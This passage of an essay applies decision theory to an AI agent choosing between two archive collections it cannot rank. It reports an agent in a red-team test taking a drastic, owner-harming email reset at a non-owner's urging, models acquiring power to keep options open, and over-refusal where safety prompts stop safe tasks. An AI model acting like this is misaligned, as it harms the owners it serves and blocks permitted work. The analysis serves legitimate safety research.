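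Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans rather than single swaps. The agent lists the plans still open to it and discards any that another open plan beats. It may then follow any remaining plan that was not beaten at an earlier stage. At 02:00 the archive's agent has three plans: stay with A+, switch to B and stay there, or switch to B and then to A. It discards the third because it is worse than the first. It may follow either of the others, but if it switches to B, it can't later switch to A, because that plan was already beaten at 02:00.

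Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that is strictly dominated by another available plan. The result holds when the agent knows what each choice will lead to. It also holds under uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from its final choices doesn't need this condition. The agent's preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

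This guarantee is in one respect stronger than the status quo rule's. Suppose an agent holding A can reach A+ only by first swapping to B, perhaps because a faster disk becomes free once the survey job has started. A status quo agent that looks one swap ahead refuses B and never gets to A+, whereas Petersen's agent considers the whole route and takes it.

Gustafsson objects to rules that look back, on the grounds that an option which is no longer available is a sunk cost. On this view, it should not matter at 02:10 that the index could have been saved at 02:00. The objection has some force for a person acting alone. I think an agent acting for a curator has a better answer to it, because the curator will judge the night as a whole and has good reason to prefer an agent whose choices make sense together.

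Wentworth raised a different worry in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan, and an observer could not tell the difference. Petersen replies that the pick reveals very little. An agent offered A, A+ and B might take B today and A+ tomorrow, which it could not do if it ranked B above A+. The curator can accept an agent that behaves single-mindedly until the copy is finished. It would be a problem if the agent still favoured the survey records next month because it had once picked them.

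### When memory fails

A rule that depends on memory can fail when the agent loses its memory. Suppose the agent has moved from A+ to B, and its process crashes and restarts without its notes. It finds that the survey records are being copied and the recordings haven't been saved. Because it has no record of A+, the memory rule gives it no reason to refuse A. An agent that keeps the status quo needs to know only what is running now, which it can read from the disk after a restart.

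*Choices without preferences*, a 2025 paper in *Psychological Review*, divides rational choice into two parts. Preference theory covers which options a person ranks above others, and "implementation theory" covers how to act when that ranking doesn't settle the choice. The paper defends two policies for such cases. A conservative policy is to keep the status quo. A coherently arbitrary policy is to make the first unranked choice however one likes, then keep later choices consistent with it.

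The paper's supplement compares these policies in a simulation. Each simulated trader holds two goods, and each good has two qualities scored from 0 to 1. A trader ranks one good above another only if it is at least as good on both qualities and better on one. Over 50 rounds, the trader receives random offers to exchange one of its goods. Pairs of traders get identical offers but follow different policies when their preferences don't settle whether to trade. The simulation runs each comparison a million times and counts how often one trader's final pair of goods is clearly better than the other's.

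With perfect memory, precedent-following traders never did worse than traders who chose at random, and often did better. Status quo traders also often beat random ones, but lost to them in 0.24% of runs. Precedent-following and status quo traders performed almost equally, with the precedent-followers clearly ahead in 0.34% of runs and never behind. When each precedent had a 1% chance of vanishing each round, status quo traders won some of the comparisons. At 10%, their advantage was much larger.

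The simulation is artificial, and the 10% forgetting rate is severe, since a precedent would survive for only about ten rounds on average. But the direction of the result is unsurprising, and it matters for software that restarts, loses its notes or works from a shortened record. According to the supplement, precedent-followers cope better with forgetting if they decline new arbitrary trades instead of deciding them at random, so a designer can combine the policies.

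Its suggestion for saving memory suits the archive. An agent could store two numbers, the ends of the range of weights consistent with its past choices, instead of a list of those choices. After choosing A over B, it would shrink the range for *w* from 0.3–0.7 to 0.5–0.7. This would keep its choices consistent for the rest of the night and rule out D, which A beats throughout the narrower range. In the morning, the agent should reset the range to 0.3–0.7, because the curator never narrowed it.

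Copies of an agent raise a similar difficulty, because one copy may not know what another remembers. Suppose one copy gives up A+ for B and hands the job to a second copy, which never saw A+ and gives up B for A. Both have obeyed the memory rule, but together they have traded A+ for A. If both had followed the status quo rule, the first would have kept A+. The memory rule would also work if the copies shared a complete log, but each copy would have to receive the log before acting.

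### What people do with unranked options

Experiments on people offer evidence on whether the behaviour Mandler defends comes from gaps in preference or from *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, though they can't settle what an agent ought to do. This difference matters for an agent that learns from its principal's record. If the curator has kept the same backup order for ten years, the reason might be a firm preference for it, a reluctance to lose what it protects, or the lack of any ranking.

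The standard evidence for loss aversion is that people ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. The supplement to *Choices without preferences* reports a test of whether this gap appears only when people own the thing. The researchers showed 470 business-school undergraduates a picture of a university mug and asked each for a cut-off price in one of four ways. One group imagined owning the mug and selling it, and another imagined buying it. The other two groups imagined owning neither the mug nor a sum of money and choosing between them. One of these groups named the amount above which they would take the money, and the other named the amount below which they would take the mug.

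| Question | Average cut-off | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the mug above | $11.23 | |
| Buy the mug below | $7.02 | $4.21 |
| Take the money above | $9.50 | |
| Take the mug below | $7.36 | $2.14 |

If people had an exact value for the mug, they would give roughly the same figure however the question was asked. Fear of losing the mug can't easily explain the $2.14 gap among people who didn't own one. The gap makes sense if, within a range of prices, people have no ranking and are reluctant to commit either way. An earlier study by Bonini and colleagues found the same reluctance in applying words. On average, the shortest man Italian participants would call tall was 181.5 cm, and the tallest they would call not tall was 160.5 cm.

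Ownership may still have widened the gap, which was about twice as large among buyers and sellers. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079), so the experiment does not rule out loss aversion alongside incomparability. The questions the students answered were also hypothetical.

The question of ownership doesn't arise in studies of deferral, because people who put off a choice have nothing to lose. Gerasimou reports that between 20% and 45% of participants deferred in such experiments, most of which used hypothetical choices. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, where they forced some participants to choose and let others pay a small cost to defer. Participants who could defer generally chose more consistently, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard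 model of rational choice did. This suggests that forced choices are poor evidence about a principal's aims.

An experiment by Roca and colleagues, which Ortoleva describes, shows how strongly a starting point can influence choices. People usually avoid bets with unknown odds, but participants who started with such a bet tended to keep it, even when they could exchange it for one with known odds. Loss aversion could explain some of this, but it would be risky to infer from their choices that they preferred unknown odds.

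### Objections to staying put

The most obvious objection is that the starting point may be arbitrary. If the agent began with the recordings because "oral" comes before "survey" in the alphabet, under the rule it would stay with them for no better reason. Mandler's argument still holds, because it concludes only that the agent won't finish worse off than it began, and that doesn't depend on why it began there. Sometimes the starting point also contains information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, suggest that an employee who knows little about pensions might sensibly accept the default contribution, on the assumption that a well-meaning administrator set it to what most people choose. The agent has a similar reason to keep a backup order that the curator set, but not one that came with the software.

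Keeping the status quo is harder to defend when the status quo is unjust. Under the rule, an archive that has always saved one community's records first will keep doing so as long as some permitted weighting favours that order. Mandler doesn't extend the rule that far, and writes that policymakers need not accept the arbitrary programmes and practices they inherit. Defenders of the rule usually reply that the curator can correct the order later, but this helps only with future backups and can't recover a collection lost tonight. If the curator has ruled out a practice as unfair, the agent should exclude it from its options before applying any fallback rule.

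The Reversal Test, devised by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and discussed by Nebel, asks people who resist a change in one direction whether they would also resist a change in the opposite direction and, if so, why the present position should happen to be best. The archive's agent would refuse to go from A+ to B and would also refuse to go from B to A+, and it can't claim that both are best. It can justify staying by the burden of switching, which Nebel lists among the good reasons for keeping things as they are, along with uncertainty and the effort of deliberating. The five minutes it had already spent would not justify staying. If switching were no burden and the agent had only one choice to make, it would have very little reason to stay.

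Keeping the status quo can also leave the agent with an option that no permitted weighting puts first. This happens if it starts with the customary quick copies (D). A coin toss between A and B would average (6.5, 5.5), which beats D's (5, 5) on both aims. The Reserve Bank paper describes the same pattern in Bewley's theory, where a mixture of two gambles can beat a status quo that neither gamble beats alone.

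The claim that the coin toss is better than D is disputed. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends the principle that one gamble is preferable to another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is preferable to one of the other's. Neither A nor B is preferable to D, so on this principle the toss isn't either. The paper shows that the principle conflicts with a standard axiom about mixtures, and rejects the axiom. Designers who don't want to take sides can still avoid making D the agent's starting point when A and B are available.

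The status quo rule has a different problem when the present state can't last. If a drive is failing, a fire is spreading or an offer is about to expire, an agent that tries to preserve the present state will get N. Comparing forecasts solves most of this problem because the agent then moves away from N, but it still has to choose what to move toward without the rule's help. The rule is therefore much better at keeping an agent to a plan than at helping it choose one, and in a fast emergency, choosing a plan may be nearly all the agent has to do.

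Finally, separate refusals can together forgo an improvement. Suppose one copy of the agent could make a change that adds 4 points of cultural worth and takes away 2 of research use. Its effect on the total is 6*w* − 2, which is negative when *w* is below one third, so the copy refuses. Another copy refuses a change that takes away 2 points of cultural worth and adds 4 of research use, because the effect on the total is 4 − 6*w*, which is negative when *w* is above two thirds. Together the changes would have added 2 points to each aim, and so 2 to the total at every weight. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* has an example with the same structure, in which a consumer has no preference about individual trades but strictly prefers the bundle they produce.

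Letting each copy swap freely doesn't solve this, because swaps can also combine into a loss. If one copy gives up 4 points of cultural worth for 2 of research use, and another gives up 4 of research use for 2 of cultural worth, each swap is defensible, but together they cost the archive 2 points on both aims. The status quo rule prevents that loss but also misses the gain from swaps that would work well together. In the trading simulation the missed gains were tiny, but the offers there were random, and a real archive might get complementary proposals every week. The remedy is to review the refused changes together. A single agent can do this from its own log, while separate copies need a shared list of what each has declined and why.

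## Reversible actions and keeping options open

The status quo rule helps little when the present state is about to end. Another common piece of advice is to prefer actions that someone can undo. Claude Code's system prompt, for example, lets the agent take reversible actions without asking. This advice is harder to apply at the archive than it looks, because the curator may be able to undo the agent's action only to find that the other options are gone.

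### Undoing an action and keeping a choice open

A *reversible action* has effects that someone can undo with a known and acceptable amount of effort and loss. An *option-preserving action* lets the principal make the original choice later. A *low-impact action* changes little compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Copying the oral recordings (A) is reversible but does not keep the other option open. The curator can delete the copy in the morning and the backup disk will be as it was, but by then the drive will have failed and the survey records will be gone. Copying the survey records (B) is reversible in the same way. An agent with permission to take any reversible action may do either, so the permission doesn't help it choose.

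Paying a recovery firm a non-refundable fee to keep the drive running until morning is irreversible, because the archive can't get its money back, but it still lets the curator choose.

Low impact is different from both keeping options open and reversibility. Doing nothing (N) has no impact by definition, yet it loses both collections. The recovery firm might have to shut down every server in the building to save one drive, which would preserve the choice but have a large impact. A low-impact action can also be irreversible, such as deleting one line from a log that has no backup. Renaming every file in the archive has a large impact, but a script can reverse it if the agent keeps a list of the old names.

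### Reversible for whom, at what cost and until when

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of reversibility for the tools that AI agents use. They count an action as exactly reversible only if someone has recorded the previous state in full, whoever undoes the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

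The condition about help matters most when the principal is away. If the agent can delete files but only a technician can restore them, the agent can't undo a deletion until the technician is available. The condition about outsiders would apply to an agent that tried to save the recordings by uploading them to a public website. The agent could take them down again, but it couldn't undo the disclosure if a stranger had already listened to a confidential interview.

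Some actions can be undone only approximately. A refund, for example, returns the money but doesn't change the fact that someone went weeks without it. Waghmare and Sufi put such cases in a separate class, and require that the difference between the restored and original states be limited and that the principal accept it. Undoing an action can also harm other people. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased edits a colleague had made in the meantime. Merging the two versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

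Many actions are reversible only for a while. A deleted file may sit in a recycle bin that the system empties at 06:00, too early for a curator who reads messages at 08:00 to restore it. If a fallback rule relies on reversibility, the action must stay reversible until the principal has returned and had time to review and undo it.

An agent should also save the old state before it acts, rather than rely on working out how to undo the action later. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a test of this on agents that revise their own instructions. Restoring a saved copy of the old prompt brought back the original behaviour, to within the variation between runs of the same agent. When a model had to undo the revision without seeing the old prompt, the original behaviour did not return. The experimenters tried only three such reversals, all very similar, so the result is only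 suggestive.

People disagree about how reversible an action is even when they share a set of definitions. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry rates 536 tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 with AI assistance and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry and 67 were more cautious. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could carry out the recovery. A "reversible" label therefore applies to a particular setting, and the agent should check whether it holds in its own.

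### Why waiting can be worth something

Economists have a precise account of why someone might pay to keep a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently, to deal with decisions such as whether to develop a stretch of wild land. Development is irreversible, the benefits are uncertain, and people will know more later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value of waiting as

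E[max(*x*, *y*)] − max(E[*x*], E[*y*]),

where *x* and *y* are the later benefits of developing and preserving, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the owner can expect from learning the facts and then choosing. The second is what the owner can expect from choosing now. The difference is never negative.

Suppose that preserving a wetland is worth 5, and that developing it is worth 10 if the nearby town grows and 0 if it doesn't, with an even chance of each. Either choice, made today, is worth 5 on average. An owner who waits to see what happens to the town gets 10 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 7.5, so waiting is worth up to 2.5 more than choosing today.

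All of that value comes from learning. Fisher points out that an owner who did not expect to know more next year would gain nothing by postponing the decision. The OECD likewise lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary element, along with uncertainty and irreversibility.

A person who keeps their options open may later learn about their own preferences as well as about the world. Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers a menu at least as good as any smaller menu taken from it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either alone. For example, a diner booking a table for next week might prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak because they don't yet know which they will want.

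The diner will know by next week, though. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, observe that this explanation of flexibility treats the gap in a person's preferences as temporary. If the person expects the gap to last, a larger menu has no such advantage, postponing the choice adds nothing, and having the choice may even be unwelcome. Their example is the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will live, and would surely have preferred not to have the choice. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* models people who dislike choosing between options they can't rank and who know they will still be uncertain when they have to choose.

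This difficulty arises at the archive if the curator who compares the two collections at 08:00 has the same range of weights as the agent had at 02:00, because the curator is then no better informed than the agent was.

### Paying to keep the drive alive

Suppose the recovery firm can keep the drive working until the curator arrives, and the drive will then last long enough to copy one collection properly. Call this option W, and let *c* be the number of points deducted for choosing it, on the same scale as the other scores. If the curator then settles on a weight *w* and picks the better collection by that weight, W scores *c* less than the higher of 2 + 8*w* and 9 − 6*w*. The largest *c* the agent should accept depends on how it treats the range of permitted weights.

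One approach is to take the weightings one at a time. At *w* = 0.7, the recordings score 7.6 and W scores 7.6 − *c*. At *w* = 0.3, the survey records score 7.2 and W scores 7.2 − *c*. Under every permitted weighting, W scores exactly *c* less than the best immediate act, although which act is best depends on the weighting. An agent that considered only options that ranked first under some permitted weighting would therefore refuse to wait, even if *c* were a hundredth of a point.

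The agent could instead treat *w* as an unknown number that the curator will reveal in the morning, with every value from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely. A and B then both score 6 on average. If the agent waits and then picks the better option, it scores an average of 6.6 when *w* is in the lower half of the range and 6.8 when it is in the upper half, or 6.7 overall, so waiting is worth up to 0.7. This is Fisher's formula applied to the curator's weight instead of the future of a town. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning after deciding to preserve from the net value of preserving. In the archive's case, the value of learning is 0.7 and the net value of keeping the drive alive is 0.7 − *c*.

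This calculation assumes that the curator will have settled on a definite weight by the morning, and that the agent has a sensible forecast of it. If the curator is still undecided and tosses a coin, W does no better than a coin toss at 02:00, even before *c* is subtracted. The value of waiting also depends on the forecast. Waiting is worth only 0.35 if the curator's weight is sure to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the weight is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, waiting is worth 1.4, the most that any forecast within the permitted range can give.

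An agent that didn't want to forecast could use *regret*, the number of points by which an option falls short of the best one under a given weighting. A cautious agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. A's largest regret is 2.8, at *w* = 0.3, and B's is also 2.8, at *w* = 0.7. Making poor copies of both collections (D) has a largest regret of 2.6, at *w* = 0.7. Waiting (W) has a regret of *c* at every weight, so this agent will wait if *c* is below 2.6.

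| How the agent treats the range of weights | Best immediate option | Most that waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Takes each permitted weighting by itself | A or B, depending on *w* | 0 |
| Treats *w* as unknown, uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | A or B, scoring 6 on average | 0.7 |
| Minimises the largest regret | D, with a largest regret of 2.6 | 2.6 |

Minimising regret needs no probabilities, but it depends only on the worst case and counts a shortfall the same under every weighting. The figure of 2.6 also makes waiting look better than it should, because the alternative is D, which no permitted weighting ranks first. If the agent could toss a coin between A and B and count the average regret of the toss, its largest regret would be 1.4, and it should then give up at most 1.4 for W.

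None of these figures includes the curator's authority to settle the matter, which is a reason to wait even if no new information arrives. If Chang is right that commitment creates value, the argument for waiting is stronger, because the curator's choice in the morning would create value that the agent's choice at night could not.

But the curator also has authority over the archive's budget, and would not want the agent to spend without limit in order to hand back a decision. The scores set a ceiling of 2.6 on *c*. Above it, D beats W under every permitted weighting, so the agent should exclude W. Below 2.6, W is undominated, and respect for the curator's authority is a legitimate reason to choose it. Below 1, W also beats D under every permitted weighting, so the poor copies drop out. Between 0 and 2.6, the scores don't determine an answer, and the curator is the best person to set a limit,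 preferably before any drive fails. A curator who would hate to wake up to such a choice could set the limit at zero.

### When reversibility is a poor guide

Waiting also uses up time, which nobody can restore. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its beliefs, which a designer can always roll back by cutting text from the agent's context, and the state of the world, which the designer can only partly roll back. The theory sets time aside as a sunk cost. That is reasonable for many office tasks, but time is short for the archive, so the agent should include delay in *c*. Suppose the recovery firm works for free, but there is a 10% chance that the drive dies overnight anyway. Under the uniform forecast, W is then worth 0.9 × 6.7, or 6.03, against 6 for acting at once, so the risk removes almost all of the advantage of waiting.

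A related objection is that everything is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, concedes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, but distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species. Both of the archive's collections are distinctive in this way, and if W is unavailable, the agent will lose one for good whatever it does. The agent then can't choose between A and B by preferring reversible actions, and needs another rule.

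The agent should count how reversible a loss is in the options' scores, not as a separate bonus. Suppose the survey team had kept its paper forms. Someone could then type the records in again, which is a good reason to save the recordings. But the forms already raise A's score for research use, so an agent that also applied a bonus for reversibility would count them twice.

A preference for reversible actions can also lead an agent to choose trivial ones. An agent could spend the night tidying log files, because it could undo every step, while the drive failed. Checking for dominated options first prevents this, since tidying logs scores no better than N, but it doesn't prevent a subtler bias. A hospital's scheduling agent that always favoured the reversible option would keep postponing operations, because it can rebook an operation but can't undo one. Each postponement might be defensible,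 but over a year the hospital would have systematically put one of its aims ahead of the others without anyone deciding to, and only a review of the whole series would show this.

The most far-reaching objection to keeping options open is that an agent can always keep more of them open by acquiring more money, computing power or access. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* examines the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." It shows formally that, under standard assumptions, even the slightest indecision makes someone who follows this rule prefer flexibility in general. An agent given the rule because its designers were worried about a few hard cases could end up valuing options in all its decisions.

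### Keeping options open without gathering power

AI researchers have tried to limit side effects with *impact measures*, penalties that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward. Two early ones directly concern keeping options open.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalises an action for reducing the agent's ability to reach other states of the world. Breaking a vase is penalised because the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the intact vase. Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) by Turner and colleagues, gives the agent auxiliary goals and penalises large changes in its ability to pursue them. In a simple version, the penalty is λ times the average of |*Q*(action) − *Q*(nothing)|, where *Q* measures how well the agent could still achieve one of those goals and λ sets the strength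 of the penalty.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. Suppose the agent protects the failing drive by giving itself administrator rights over every server in the archive, and its scores on three auxiliary goals rise from 5 to 8, 9 and 10. Relative reachability imposes no penalty, because the agent can still reach every state it could before. Attainable utility preservation imposes a penalty of 4λ, because the scores changed by an average of 4. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, reports that in simple simulated environments agents with this penalty avoided side effects and still earned their main reward, even when the auxiliary goals were random.

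These measures are a poor fit for the archive, though, because they protect the agent's ability to act rather than the curator's. Attainable utility preservation also compares each action with doing nothing (N), so N carries no penalty. With a large enough penalty weight λ, the agent would do nothing and lose both collections.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises the method by letting designers replace *Q* with any scoring function, which could in principle be the curator's ability to choose. It also adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent is running, instead of fixing λ in advance, and gives formal guarantees about how often the agent will violate the limit. Other recent work rates actions one at a time before they run. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. As Waghmare and Sufi describe it, it searches for a sequence of steps that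 would undo a proposed action and rejects the action if it scores below a threshold.

Rating each action on its own would not have helped at the archive, because A and B would both pass. The choice between them is final because the drive is failing, not because of anything the agent does.

The resource objection is therefore a reason to define narrowly what the agent should preserve. An option-preserving action should keep a particular choice open for a particular person until a stated time, using only resources the agent already has permission to use. W qualifies if the curator has approved the recovery firm and its fee, but taking over the archive's other servers in case they prove useful does not.

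### How agents handle irreversible steps

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in early 2026 in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make several AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own machines. One of them, Ash, which belonged to a researcher named Chris, faced a small version of this problem. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a made-up password, and Ash agreed, within limits, to keep it secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email.

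The agent, Ash, had no tool for deleting email. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" solution. It asked Natalie to confirm, received approval twice and went ahead. Ash lost access to its mail, and Chris had to reinstall everything by hand. The email was still in the account on the provider's website.

Ash did check before taking a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the email gone, not the person who owned the mail setup. The reset was reversible for Chris, who could repeat a long installation, but not for Ash. Ash could have done something less drastic, such as leaving the email alone until it had asked Chris or, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, asking Natalie to change the password. They see a possible tension between secrecy and obedience but don't consider a conflict of values proven. The study was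 designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

Larger tests suggest that models often fail to treat irreversible steps differently from others. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which is identical except for one change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something, such as altering a record or sending money. When they should have held back, they did so 58.5% of the time on these tasks and 61.8% of the time on tasks that only asked for information. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the exact scores are out of date.

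One task asked for a flight to be cancelled and rebooked under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Looking for a new seat first would have avoided the harm, because an agent that found none would still have the original booking. Doing the irreversible step last is probably the easiest way to preserve an option, and the agent can do it without anyone's help.

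*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models notice that merely reading something can remove an option. In its 60 short puzzles, a model can read records and then travel back in time to make a change, but whatever it has read becomes fixed. In one puzzle, a dance can go ahead only if a dragon head was on the troupe's van. If the model looks at a photo of the hall, it will probably see the head still there and can then no longer go back and load it, so looking cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

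DeepSeek Flash looked at such records in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seemed to understand the rule but applied it too late. After a harmful look, they almost always gave up the blocked change or said that it would fail. A one-sentence general warning removed between a third and a half of these three models' mistakes. Putting the same warning under every record cut the rates to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet, even though it didn't identify which records were harmful. Time travel is an artificial setting, but the result suggests that designers should put reminders about irreversibility next to each action and not only in the agent's general instructions.

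Agents also have trouble repairing a step that has gone wrong. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a common fault in which a remote system carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. For example, an agent that charges a customer may see an error, try again and charge the customer twice. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 80% of tasks when nothing went wrong. After a lost confirmation, they recovered in about 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete, and 58% of all trials produced duplicates.

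Those figures reflect the surrounding software's policy of automatically repeating failed requests as much as they reflect the models' abilities. When Sah and colleagues changed the remote systems to ignore repeated requests, recovery rose to 97%. On four tasks where they could compare the two methods, checking what had happened before trying again raised recovery from 43% to 75%. Whether an agent can undo or repair something seems to depend heavily on the systems around it, which designers can prepare in advance. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that none of several prominent benchmarks checks whether an agent kept what it would need to reverse an action.

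Telling models to be careful can also make them stop when it is safe to act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, gave seven models 120 unsafe scenarios, in which they lacked some information or permission, and 24 safe ones, in which they had everything they needed. With no special instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 62% of the unsafe scenarios but completed only 29% of the safe ones. When a written safety policy was added to its prompt, GPT-4o stopped in 83% of the unsafe scenarios, up from 53%, but the number of safe tasks it completed fell from 19 to one. Software that checked each action before it ran did better than the written policy, stopping 88% to 91% of unsafe cases and allowing 75% to 92% of safe ones, depending on the model.

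Such checks usually end by asking a person, which is a problem when no one is there. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through a gate that requests approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The gate would have stopped all 29 of the harmful actions they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. It would also have requested approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs. With no one to answer, an agent using the gate to favor reversible actions would be left waiting at each request.

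## Provisional choices flagged for review

An agent can make a *provisional choice* instead of stopping each time it would ask for approval. It acts on the choice at once but records it as unsettled and due for review by its principal. The record includes the options the agent considered, why it could not rank them, the rule it used to select one, what the principal can still change, and when the principal will review the choice.

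A choice can be provisional even if nobody can undo the action. If the agent copies the survey records (B) and the oral recordings are lost, the loss is final, but the curator can still decide whether survey records should come first when the next drive fails. A reversible action can also become permanent if nobody reviews it. Suppose the agent restricts a folder to staff until the curator can decide who should see it. Anyone with the right permission could lift the restriction in a minute, but if no one reviews it, it may still be in place in five years.

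### A record for the morning

Suppose the agent cannot reach anyone, draws lots between A and B, and copies B. Its record could be as short as this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options considered | A (copy the oral recordings), B (copy the survey records), D (poor copies of both). N (do nothing) excluded: worse than all three at every weight |
| Why the agent could not rank them | Permitted *w* runs from 0.3 to 0.7. B leads A below 0.5, and A leads B above it. D never comes first. No answer from the curator at 02:01 or the deputy at 02:03 |
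| Rule that selected one | Random draw between A and B at 02:04. The draw is no evidence that B matters more |
| What the curator can still change | The drive failed at 02:40, so A is no longer possible. The curator can ask the interviewers whether they kept their own recordings, set an order for the next failure, and approve or cancel the catalogue update, which is on hold |
| Review | Curator at 08:00 today, or the deputy if the curator has not replied by 17:00 |

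At 08:00, the curator needs the fourth entry most. "Reversible: yes" would be true of the copy, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted the recordings.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an agent that goes ahead despite uncertainty usually doesn't log what it did not know or what it assumed instead. Later steps then build on the assumption, and nobody can find the moment at which a person might have stepped in. They propose that the agent pause and record which condition was unmet, what it did about it and how that turned out. Without such a record, they point out, a sensible pause looks the same from outside as a crash. The archive has a similar problem, because a copy of B that the agent chose by lot is identical to one it made because B was better.

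They designed their record for agents that stop, but an agent that goes ahead needs one at least as much. Their tests also suggest that separate software should write the record, rather than the model. With no special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the specific reason in about 49% of the cases where it stopped, and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 96%. When separate software did the checking, the figure was 100% for every model, because the software filled in the reason. The archive's agent already computes the scores and the range of weights, so ordinary code could copy them into the record without relying on the model to include them.

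### How courts decide for the time being

Courts often have to act before they can decide a case. A company that accuses a rival of infringing its patent may wait years for a trial, and the harm may be done by then. A judge can therefore grant an *interim injunction*, an order that restrains the rival until the trial. The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *American Cyanamid Co -v- Ethicon Ltd* (1975). American Cyanamid had a patent on a synthetic surgical stitch that the body absorbs. Ethicon, the dominant supplier of the older catgut stitches, was about to launch a synthetic stitch of its own.

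Two lower courts had looked at the same written evidence to see whether American Cyanamid had a good enough case, and had reached opposite conclusions. Lord Diplock, with whom the other four judges agreed, held that judges should not conduct a trial in advance. They should take these steps instead:

1. The judge checks that there is a serious question to try. The claim needs a real prospect of success, but it need not be likely to succeed.
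2. The judge supposes that the claimant will win at trial, and considers whether money could make up for what it loses in the meantime. If so, and if the defendant could pay, the judge should normally refuse the order, however strong the claim looks.
3. If money would not be enough, the judge supposes that the defendant will win. A claimant who wants an order must promise to pay for any loss it causes if the claim fails. If that payment would be adequate and the claimant could afford it, the risk to the defendant is no reason to refuse.
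4. If there is doubt about either remedy, the judge weighs the "balance of convenience", which means comparing the harm each side would suffer from an order, or a refusal, that turned out to be wrong.
5. If the other factors are even, it is prudent to preserve the status quo. An order against something the defendant has not yet begun only delays it, while an order against an established business would force it to start again.

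The judge may compare the strength of the two cases only near the end, and only if the harm that money cannot repair is similar on both sides and undisputed evidence shows that one case is far stronger.

Ethicon's stitch was not yet on sale, so an injunction would close no factories and put nobody out of work. American Cyanamid was building up a new market, and without an injunction it would lose the chance to expand that market before its patent expired in 1980. The House of Lords restored the injunction.

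The order did not decide whether Ethicon had infringed the patent. The evidence was incomplete and no one had cross-examined the witnesses, so Lord Diplock thought that any view on the merits would only embarrass the trial judge. The promise to pay damages also lets the judge grant an order without first deciding who is right, because it protects a defendant who turns out to be right.

A trial should settle whether Ethicon infringed, but no further evidence would show the archive's agent that A is better than B. Lord Diplock's steps would not help it choose either. Each collection's score already reflects whether someone could replace it, and if the agent has not started copying anything, there is no status quo worth preserving. The agent can still model its choice on the order, which takes effect at once, contains no finding about who is right, and lasts only until someone with more authority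 takes up the question.

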